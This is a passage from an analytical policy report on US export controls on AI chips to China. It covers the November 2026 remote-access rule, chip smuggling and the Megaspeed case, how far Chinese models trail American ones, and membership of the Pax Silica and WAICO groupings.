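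A rule on company ownership also became part of the bargaining with China. In September 2025, BIS extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organizations, which would have made it harder to avoid a listing by setting up a subsidiary. BIS suspended the rule that November after a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until January 10, 2027. CoCom's members had also loosened their controls when relations with Moscow improved, but the United States went from refusing H20 exports to approving them within about three months.

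### The interim final rule of November 2026

Until late 2026, Chinese companies could usually rent chips abroad that they could not buy. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and repeated this view in 2014. A data center in Malaysia could therefore lawfully buy American chips and let a company in Beijing train a model on them.

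BIS restricts remote access to advanced chips through an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026, RIN 0694-AK50). BIS released the rule for public inspection on November 16, 2026, and it took effect on November 19, while comments are due by January 19, 2027. The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice and comment, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence because an executive order requires agencies to do so, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026).

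BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The announcement followed a public dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under scrutiny for possibly diverting Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to blacklist the company but the Commerce Department had not, AsiaOne reports. Megaspeed said it complied with the law.

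Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal, and the Secretary of Commerce can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The requirement does not apply to chips for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided that the exporter reports certain information. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without this license, while a Malaysian competitor needs one.

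**Data centers that serve Chinese companies.** The other main control applies worldwide and depends on the data center's customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center providing more than 12 million TPP to companies based in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, or to their subsidiaries. Under US export rules, a supplier that is aware of a high probability that this will happen counts as knowing it. The rule's summary says the control concerns data centers outside the embargoed countries that serve companies from those countries, although Johnson describes it as covering data centers located in them.

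Dividing 12 million by each chip's TPP gives a limit of about 2,400 A100s, 758 H200s or 333 B200s. Developers train leading models on tens of thousands of chips or more, so the limit leaves room only for much smaller projects. An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between several of its own sites, because BIS counts data centers together if they are networked to operate as one. A Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts of computing power from unconnected suppliers, but training one large model that way would be hard because the chips must exchange data constantly.

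The control also applies after a chip is sold. Morrison Foerster notes that if a data center bought chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the limit, the change of use can itself require a license. The control has an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. BIS considers them less of a security threat than the training of advanced models. A company such as ByteDance needs computing power for both purposes, so its suppliers will have to find out which use they are supplying.

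Data centers that already provided this much computing power when the rule appeared have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "may face future export restrictions". This wording reflects a legal difficulty, because a data center that already has its chips may not be exporting anything when it rents them out. Washington's strongest threat is therefore to withhold the center's next shipment of chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable.

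**Chip factories.** The rule also tightens a January 2025 measure, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Under that measure, factories and packaging companies must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. BIS adopted it after researchers found a component made by TSMC in a Huawei AI processor. The new rule leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption if the chip's designer or the designer's parent company is in a country to which AI chip exports require a license.

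BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide license requirement. According to Morrison Foerster, it kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, as well as an exception for companies involved in manufacturing chips. It also restored the earlier license requirements for the groups of countries covered in 2023.

The performance thresholds for individual chips appear to be unchanged. The rule's summary describes its changes in detail and mentions no new chip threshold for TPP or performance density. The figure of 12 million applies to the computing power a data center provides. The summary also mentions no change to the January 2026 policy on the H200, so Chinese companies can apparently still apply to buy that chip directly.

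The new system burdens fewer countries than the Diffusion Rule would have. India, Poland and Switzerland avoid a worldwide license requirement, while four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil have lost their mostly license-free access. BIS will monitor any other country that tolerates evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system. A government that wants to stay off the list therefore has a reason to enforce U.S. controls in its own data centers.

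### Tracking chips after sale

The November rule relies on suppliers and data centers to investigate their customers. The Chip Security Act, which members of both houses of Congress introduced in May 2025, would instead require controlled chips to have a way to verify their location, and exporters to report signs of diversion. One method is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server at a known place. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer shows that the chip is within a certain distance. Location checks would make it easier to detect chips moved from Malaysia to China, but would not show who was renting a chip that had stayed in Malaysia.

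In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department explicit power to control the use of chips over a network. The November rule relies mainly on the department's existing power to control the supply of chips.

### Controls on models

The Diffusion Rule contained the first US export control specifically for AI model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. It covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, except open-weight models. Exporters would have needed a license to send a covered model's weights to most of the world, with exceptions for companies from the first tier.

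This control never operated in practice, and the November 2026 rule removed the category for model weights from the control list. Even in force, it would have done little to stop foreigners from using American models over the internet, because BIS has historically held that using software on an American server is not an export if the user cannot download it and receives no code or other controlled technology. Developers can set stricter limits themselves. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped offering its Claude models to companies more than half owned by entities in China or other countries it does not serve, wherever those companies operate.

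## Have the US controls slowed Chinese AI?

American officials want to keep China from training and running advanced AI on the scale that American companies can. Under the controls, fewer chipmaking machines should mean fewer good chips, which should mean less computing power, and in turn weaker models or fewer people using them. A large effect at one step can fade by the next, so the effects on chipmaking, total computing power, model quality and the share of AI infrastructure that Chinese companies supply need to be judged separately.

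### Chipmaking

Each generation of chipmaking process is named by a length in nanometers, though the number no longer measures a physical size. A lower number means more transistors per square millimeter and less electricity per calculation. The best factories print chips with the ASML machines that the Netherlands has withheld from China. China's largest contract chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), has to print the finest layers in several passes with older machines, which takes longer and ruins more chips. The historian Chris Miller argues in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) that SMIC would otherwise have received its first advanced machine in 2019. It would probably have bought many more and become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after TSMC.

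SMIC has improved despite the controls, but slowly. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made with SMIC's N+3 process. The process packs transistors more densely than its predecessor, but it still belongs to the 7-nanometer class and is much less energy-efficient than its foreign rivals. TSMC began mass production at 7 nanometers in 2018.

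SMIC has a 5-nanometer-class process that costs an estimated 40 to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent, according to a commentary from the Asia Society. Its yield, the share of chips that work, is reportedly about a third of TSMC's. Each working chip costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's if the estimate already accounts for the low yield, but about 4.2 to 4.5 times as much if the estimate is per wafer, the silicon disc on which many chips are printed at once.

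The volume of AI chips China can make is limited too. According to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026), 15 Chinese AI chip companies were competing for SMIC's 7-nanometer production lines in July 2026. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reported the following month that SMIC was using 93.7% of its total capacity and raising prices. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter, 90.8% of it from China, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), in the state-run Global Times. However, the AI-related demand that beat SMIC's forecast was for power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, which do not need its most advanced lines, so SMIC's growth under the controls does not necessarily mean it is catching up.

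Memory is another bottleneck. Miller reported in 2025 that Chinese companies had bought from abroad or smuggled in most of the high-bandwidth memory in Huawei's AI processors. The Chinese memory maker CXMT announced a new generation of products in September 2026, but the two chips it showed were a type used mainly in phones and laptops.

The most important recent development may be a Chinese prototype of ASML's most advanced kind of chipmaking machine. Former ASML engineers reportedly built it in a secure Shenzhen laboratory with parts from older machines, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. ASML took nearly two decades to go from a prototype to commercial production. China may need less time because it knows the approach works, but so far the controls on chipmaking tools have clearly slowed its chip industry.

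### Total computing power

Nobody has a full count of the world's AI chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found about 75% of the computing power in its sample in the United States and 15% in China. The sample covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world total, and Chinese companies have good reason not to publicize their chips.

Feith (2026), a former Trump administration official now at the Hudson Institute, testified in the Senate in June 2026 that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and might be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, still lagged Nvidia's H100 from 2022. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that Huawei has since brought forward its next model, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027.

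China also makes fewer chips. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress in 2025 that Huawei would produce only 200,000 AI chips that year, while China had legally imported about a million weakened Nvidia chips in 2024. At Feith's ratio, Huawei's output would equal 25,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's best chips, about as many as the United States approved for one state-backed company in the United Arab Emirates in November 2025.

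Lutnick's forecast covered one company and is now out of date. CSIS reports that Alibaba alone has delivered more than 100,000 of its own AI processors, which CSIS compares to Nvidia's H20, and that at least nine Chinese chipmakers have passed 10,000 shipments or orders. A company can also make up for weak chips by linking more of them together, which takes more electricity and more complicated networking. China has plenty of cheap electricity, so the gap between whole data centers is probably smaller than the gap between single chips, though it is still large. The controls explain part of it.

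### Smuggled and rented chips

China also gets computing power from smuggled chips, which official sales figures miss. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Center for a New American Security, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence consists largely of scattered reports and cases.

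By the US government's measure of processing performance, an H100 does nearly seven times as much arithmetic as an H20. If all the chips were H100s, even the median of 140,000 would match about 940,000 H20s, nearly as much arithmetic as the million weakened chips that China imported legally that year. The chips at the low end of the range would match only about 67,000 H20s.

Court cases give a minimum for chip smuggling, since they cover only what investigators have found. By November 2026, US prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations involving semiconductors worth billions of dollars, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The largest alleged scheme involved about $2.5 billion of servers. That would buy about 55,000 chips at roughly $45,000 each, the price Malaysian import records imply for one of Nvidia's newest models.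 The true number could be lower because servers contain other expensive parts, or higher if the chips were older and cheaper.

Huawei's largest known source was a shell company that illegally obtained more than two million chips for it from TSMC until 2024, according to Miller. Huawei's Ascend 910C processor uses two such chips, so they could have been used to make up to about a million processors. Chinese production figures that include these chips overstate what Chinese factories can make.

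Rented computing power is harder to measure because no chip crosses the Chinese border and data centers seldom name their customers. Reuters put the value of restricted Nvidia chips in data centers used by Chinese AI companies at billions of dollars, but that figure doesn't show how much computing time Chinese customers bought. At a Senate hearing in December, the committee's chairman cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand but gave no amount (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Most of this renting was legal before the November 2026 rule.

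Smuggling on this scale weakens the controls, but they still have an effect. Smuggled chips cost more and come without normal support, and a company that relies on them cannot plan a large data center with confidence. The analyst Sanders told The Cipher Brief that even with current smuggling, the controls impose "a large differential cost on China’s AI development."

### The Megaspeed inquiry

The Singapore cloud company Megaspeed reportedly bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years. The US Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 for possible export violations and requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026). The Justice Department has since taken over the criminal investigation.

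Singapore opened its own inquiry in February 2025, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Police suspected false declarations about servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and wanted to know whether the servers had gone on to another country. In February 2026 they found too little evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offense over the declarations, but warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role. The investigation of the company and six other people continues. The ministry complained that the American server maker Supermicro had cooperated little and that US authorities had given limited help despite repeated requests. It also noted that Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Even a cooperative partner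 may therefore be investigating a different offense from the one that concerns Washington.

Nvidia's sales ban does not seem to have stopped all deliveries. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation that found at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 chips in Malaysian records of Megaspeed's November 2025 imports. Bloomberg also found that Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners that was 50,000 too low. Neither finding proves that chips were diverted to China, because they could still be in Malaysia.

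On December 8, 2026, US prosecutors made their most direct accusation so far, alleging in an updated indictment that a Chinese electronics executive working on behalf of Megaspeed conspired to divert servers to China (Broadband Breakfast, *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China*, 2026). Prosecutors say some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military (*CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips*, 2026). The alleged $2.5 billion covers servers for Megaspeed and others. The Supermicro case that the Asia Society discussed months earlier involves the same sum, so the two figures should not be added together. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

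Megaspeed says that it takes export controls "extremely seriously" and has hired an American law firm to count its chips. A week before the indictment, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China, according to *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* (Stanciuc, 2026). But CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) reports that he mostly answered "I do not recall" or "I don't know" when questioned in the House. Huang had a financial interest in the sales and an undisclosed relationship with Megaspeed's former chief executive, so independent evidence should count for more than those assurances.

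### The gap between models

Chinese models are close behind American ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) estimated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, does about as well as the best publicly available closed models did roughly three months earlier. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) found a larger gap in cybersecurity, of six to seven months.

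These comparisons are between open and closed models, so they don't isolate the effect of chips. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. Amazon had unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips and still trailed Kimi, which suggests that skill, spending and companies' decisions about what to release also matter. A closed Chinese model might be ahead of Kimi, and American laboratories may have stronger models that they have not released.

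Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, may also narrow the gap. It takes less computing power than developing the same abilities independently, so a Chinese laboratory that learns from American models can stay close behind without having the chips to move ahead. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) cites a CNBC report that American efforts to limit distillation, combined with tighter access to chips, could widen the gap through 2027. The article appeared in the Global Times, which normally stresses Chinese progress, but it quotes a Chinese industry expert who also expects the gap at the top to last "for quite some time."

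### China without the controls

A small gap does not show that the controls failed. Their effect is the difference between Chinese AI today and Chinese AI as it would have been without them, and nobody can observe the latter. The measured three-month gap is consistent with different effects. If Chinese developers would have matched American ones with access to any chip they wanted, the controls explain the whole gap. If they would have been three months behind anyway, the controls have had no effect on model quality. If they would have been six months ahead, the controls have set them back nine months.

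Indirect evidence, including developers' own statements, points to a real chip shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been its problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." A company might exaggerate a shortage to win state support or excuse a delay, but DeepSeek's behavior fits the complaint. It restricted access to its service after releasing its R1 model in early 2025, presumably because it had too few chips to meet demand. According to the Asia Society, the Chinese developer Zhipu limited new sign-ups for its coding product to 20% of their earlier daily number after releasing its GLM 4.7 model in December 2025. American companies also ration popular products, so these cases would be more convincing with a comparison of how often and for how long each side does so.

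A reported delay at DeepSeek is further evidence that the controls have slowed Chinese AI. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had postponed its R2 model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and had gone back to Nvidia's for training. This is close to the comparison researchers need, because the same company tried to do the same job on both kinds of chip.

Rental prices, however, suggest that chips were not scarce in China, since a shortage should make them more expensive to rent there than elsewhere. In September 2024 the Financial Times reported that small Chinese cloud companies charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight Nvidia A100 chips, compared with about $10 in the United States, which had banned sales of the A100 to China two years earlier. Media reports that Miller cites also suggest that as many as 80% of China's AI chips may have been idle.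 One possible explanation is that state-owned companies bought chips for political reasons and ran them badly, while the best laboratories could not get enough of the newest ones. Low prices for old chips in small data centers do not rule out a shortage of large, reliable clusters.

Changes that follow each new rule could help show the controls' effect, but they need to be dated carefully. CSIS reports that China's output of integrated circuits fell by 9.8% in 2022, after the controls were introduced. The first broad controls began on October 7 of that year, so they could have affected less than three months of that year's production. Covid lockdowns and a worldwide slump in demand for electronics are more likely causes.

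The evidence suggests that the controls have limited how many people Chinese companies can serve more than how good their best models are. Miller reached a similar view in 2025, though even the effect on deployment was uncertain. This pattern would explain why a company can match American benchmark scores and still have to turn customers away, since running a benchmark takes only a few copies of a model.

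### Who supplies the data centers

Chinese chipmakers have taken much of Nvidia's former market in China. CSIS cites a projection by the research firm TrendForce that they will supply 50% of the country's AI chips in 2026. Chinese production has grown, but some of the change in market share reflects lost imports. If Chinese companies supplied 20 of every 100 chips and imports then fell from 80 to 20, the domestic share would rise from 20% to 50% with no increase in Chinese production.

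Chinese companies had hardly any presence abroad when Miller reviewed the evidence in July 2025. The only example Miller found was a plan to install 3,000 Huawei chips in Malaysia, which the Malaysian government later retracted. Huawei had few chips to export because it had too few for its customers at home. The Asia Society cites this shortage as a reason not to sell the H200 to China, because Huawei could export more of its chips if Chinese laboratories bought American ones.

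Chinese models have spread much more widely than Chinese chips. The Asia Society reports that they account for nearly 30% of global open-source AI use. Foreign companies can run these models on Nvidia hardware, so the controls have limited the influence China gains from chips without preventing it from gaining influence through models.

### Substitution and counter-controls

China has responded with money, pressure on buyers and more efficient use of the chips it has. Zhipu trained its GLM-5 model entirely on Chinese chips, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026). Programmers have also adapted popular open-source software to run DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several Huawei systems. Better software gets more out of the same hardware, but American companies can copy published methods and use them on many more chips.

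Chinese officials have discouraged purchases of American chips even when Washington allowed them. After the United States approved sales of the H200, Beijing urged companies not to buy American processors "unless absolutely necessary" and was reportedly planning to limit imports, according to CSIS. In 2024 it reportedly told telecommunications companies to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. By late November 2026, shipments of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, had stopped. An analyst told the Global Times that a long halt could speed up the move to domestic chips.

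China was already trying to replace foreign chips with domestic ones before the controls of October 2022, although critics argue that the controls caused this substitution. The government set up its first large chip investment fund in 2014, with 139 billion yuan, and a second in 2019, with 204 billion, according to ITIF (2025). In plans from 2014 and 2015, it aimed for domestic companies to meet 70% of the country's demand for chips by the end of 2025. US action against ZTE and Huawei, which came before the controls, may have influenced the second fund.

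The older plans produced disappointing results, so the controls may have made a difference. Domestic companies met only about 30% of demand for chips in 2025. Chinese buyers had long preferred foreign products because they were better, and CSIS argues that the controls changed this by making foreign supply unreliable. Chinese toolmakers held only 10 to 15% of their home market before the controls tightened. Their share rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, above the official target of 30%. The government also created a third chip fund in 2024, with 344 billion yuan, about 70% more than the second.

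This timing supports a modest version of the claim, that the controls gave private companies a reason to share China's existing ambition to replace foreign chips. Much of the progress has been in equipment for making older kinds of chip, where the gap was already smaller. Replacing a foreign tool for making 28-nanometer chips, which go into products such as cars and appliances, does little for a laboratory that needs the best AI processors.

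China has also restricted exports of materials whose supply it dominates, often soon after Western restrictions. In 2023 it announced export licensing for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, days after the Netherlands published its rules on chipmaking tools. On December 3, 2024, one day after a major tightening of the US controls, it banned exports of both metals to the United States. In October 2025 it announced rare-earth restrictions within two weeks of a US rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The licensing it introduced for seven rare earths in April 2025, however, was a response to American tariffs rather than chip controls. The threat of restrictions worked at least once, since the truce of November 2025 suspended the American rule on subsidiaries along with China's October restrictions. Any estimate of what the US controls can achieve therefore has to account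 for the possibility that the United States might give some of them up in negotiations with China.

### Tighter or looser controls

The evidence supports Miller's mixed verdict on the controls. Controls on chipmaking tools have worked well, because China has no substitute for ASML's best machines. Controls on chips have not stopped Chinese companies from building competitive models, but the shortage of chips has kept China from supplying AI infrastructure to the rest of the world. Miller leaves open whether this will last, which depends on how fast China can expand chip production, how many chips it can smuggle and whether future progress requires ever more computing power. A shift toward models that do more of their computation while answering users would hurt China most in deployment. If the greatest economic gains come from specialized products, a shortage of computing power would matter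 less.

People who think the controls are working say the policy is meant to cause hardship in Chinese laboratories. The Asia Society argues that a company loses time it cannot recover if it has to use worse chips or rent computing power abroad during a period of explosive growth. Supporters expect the benefits to grow because the gap in chip performance is growing. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy for President Biden's National Security Council, cites similar signs of success in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. Supporters see smuggling as a reason for better enforcement, such as location checks on exported chips. McGuire and Feith both served in governments that imposed or tightened controls, so neither is a neutral judge of the results.

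The argument for allowing more chip sales to China concerns the longer term. Daniel Castro, who heads ITIF, a think tank whose supporters include corporations, accepts that the controls have delayed projects and forced Chinese companies to use worse technology. But in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (2026), he argues that each customer who leaves Nvidia helps pay for Huawei's research, and that programmers who learn Huawei's software stop improving Nvidia's. The controls could therefore create a permanent competitor while delaying China only temporarily. Brookings has published a related argument that the United States has already lost the Chinese AI chip market, and that extending controls to third countries would isolate American companies further.

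Beijing's conduct weakens the argument for loosening the controls. If the Chinese government discourages companies from buying the H200, offering it to them will not keep them dependent on Nvidia. It might only help them through the shortage while Huawei catches up. The Brookings commentary *If superintelligence isn’t imminent* also based its case on the belief that AI progress had plateaued by February 2026. Progress has been rapid since then, which by the commentary's reasoning makes a delay of even a few years more valuable.

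The best-known advocates on both sides have money at stake. Nvidia's Huang defends licensed chip sales to China as a way to preserve American influence and avoid giving Huawei a protected market, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes selling China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Nvidia would earn revenue from the sales, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use the chips.

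The controls have delayed Chinese chipmaking and made computing power scarcer, but they have also given Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from each other. Much of the dispute is about which time frame matters. The trade-off is good for the United States if the next few years of AI development matter most, but it may not be if the contest lasts decades. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that controls on hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI.

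## Have countries sorted themselves into an American and a Chinese camp?

Governments have little say over which US license list their country is on, but they choose which international groups to join. Since 2026 there have been two such groups for AI, Pax Silica, led by the United States, and WAICO, based in Shanghai. Comparing their membership lists shows how many governments have signed up with one side. Better evidence on whether blocs exist is whose chips, cloud services and models each country uses, which the lists don't show.

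### What Pax Silica offers

The US State Department runs Pax Silica to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chip factories, data centers and models. In practice this mostly means depending less on China. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the founding declaration in December 2025, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). Singapore Law Watch reports that signatories say they will build trusted networks and data centers and work together on "strategic stacks", which include software platforms and leading AI models.

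An academic at the National University of Singapore told Fortune (2025) that the group's growth would depend on concrete mechanisms such as financing, standards or coordinated procurement. Some small ones have since appeared. The United States has proposed a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama and a $250 million fund, which is about 5% of what the cloud company Megaspeed reportedly spent on Nvidia chips in two years. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) raises doubts about how officials will finance and monitor the project and the fund. The State Department is also setting up a training program with Stanford University for entrepreneurs, engineers and manufacturing leaders, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026).

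The most concrete project is a planned 4,000-acre industrial zone in the Philippines. Asia Society argues that most Southeast Asian states can get investment, market access and mineral partnerships through bilateral deals with the United States, without formally aligning with it. Formal alignment makes the most sense for a country that gets something extra, as the Philippines did with its zone.

The zone has also caused trouble in the Philippines. In May 2026, the head of the Philippine agency responsible for the site said the United States had asked for American law to apply there and for its personnel to have diplomatic immunity. The Philippines refused. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, denied seeking immunity and said the aim was legal certainty for investors. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) describes mass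 protests against the project that November.

In the same month, ten countries signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, on preventing the unauthorized transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists them as the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The same ten were the first to sign the original declaration. None of the European Union or Latin American participants signed the new one, so the group taking on more specific work is much smaller than the full membership. A commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), calls the group an "exclusive small circle".

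### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program in July 2025. Groups of companies propose complete packages for foreign buyers, covering chips and servers, cloud services, data systems, models, security and applications. The Commerce Department chooses among the proposals, and the winners can get help from federal lenders such as the Export-Import Bank. Companies had submitted 78 applications by July 2026. These show interest among American sellers, but only signed contracts will show how much demand there is from foreign governments.

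The program could create more dependence than Pax Silica. A government that bought a full package would rely on American suppliers at every layer of the AI stack. If it later changed sides, it would have to replace several layers at once, whereas a government that buys each layer separately can replace one supplier and keep the rest. The order came before Pax Silica and does not limit sales to Pax Silica members, so a WAICO member could in principle buy a package.

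### What China offers

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 but did not win formal approval for it that year, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization for promoting AI cooperation and global governance. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) also lists technology exchange and joint research among WAICO's aims.

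The practical help consists mainly of training and aid. Starr (2026) reports in *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* that China plans 5,000 training places over five years, centers for applying AI in several developing regions, and wider access to Mazu, its AI-based weather-warning platform. If China divided the places equally among the 37 other founding members, each would get about 27 a year. That many trained officials would make a noticeable difference to a small ministry but very little to a national technology industry.

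China's open-weight models are probably more useful to most countries than the training, and countries can download them without joining WAICO. Chinese AI chips are much harder to get, since Huawei has struggled to supply even its customers at home. China therefore has the most to offer in models, while the United States is strongest in chips and cloud services, and a government can use Chinese models together with American chips and cloud services.

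Members also have their own reasons for joining. Starr quotes Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, who hopes to use the organization to promote Russian AI abroad. Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, Airlangga Hartarto, said that WAICO was "not necessarily at odds" with Pax Silica because the two have different priorities.

### Which commitments bind

Four texts make up the two sides' formal commitments.

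| Text | Date | Signatories | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 25 by August 2026 | Non-binding declaration |
| AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | 35 by August 2026 | Policy statement |
| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | 10 | Declaration that sets up working groups |
| WAICO founding agreement | July 2026 | 38 by November 2026 | Treaty |

The AI Opportunity Statement is part of the American initiative but separate from the Pax Silica Declaration. Its signatories favor pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). At least ten of the statement's 35 signatories had not signed the Pax Silica Declaration. The San Francisco Declaration provides for five working groups on protecting strategic technologies and critical infrastructure, but it imposes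 no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

Only the WAICO agreement is a treaty, and signing a treaty that requires ratification does not normally bind a state to it. China ratified the agreement first, in early November 2026. Russia's government accepted it later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026).

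The WAICO treaty seems to demand less of its members than the non-binding Pax Silica Declaration does. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) found no mention of commitments on data sharing, access to computing power, procurement or controlled technology in Kazakhstan's legal summary of the treaty. The declaration sets expectations about investment screening, secure infrastructure and the protection of sensitive technology, all of which could affect purchases from China.

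Neither group has a published rule that forbids members from buying from the other side. The terms that can stop a purchase are mainly in US export licenses and in loan contracts that require the borrower to use Chinese suppliers. A Pax Silica member that ignored the declaration would not break a treaty, but it might have more trouble getting chips.

### The overlap between the lists

Twenty-six states and the European Union participate in Pax Silica. ITIF's count of 25 signatories is consistent with this if it excludes the EU and the Netherlands, which participates but has not signed. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that 38 countries were founding members of WAICO, according to the state news agency Xinhua (Cao and Sun, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*).

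Starr's list and the ministry's account of the ceremony name the first 29 signatories. Twelve are in Asia, ten in Africa and seven elsewhere, which matches the breakdown in AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names another eight that signed on July 30 and 31: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. That makes 37 names, and one founding member is still unidentified.

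Kazakhstan is the only country on both lists. Some published lists also put Singapore in WAICO, but its government was still undecided in September 2026. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information told parliament that the country had been invited and would consider the invitation alongside its other links with China (MDDI, 2026). Singapore could be the unidentified member only if it joined within the following two months.

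The number of states in at least one group is therefore:

26 + 38 − 1 = 63

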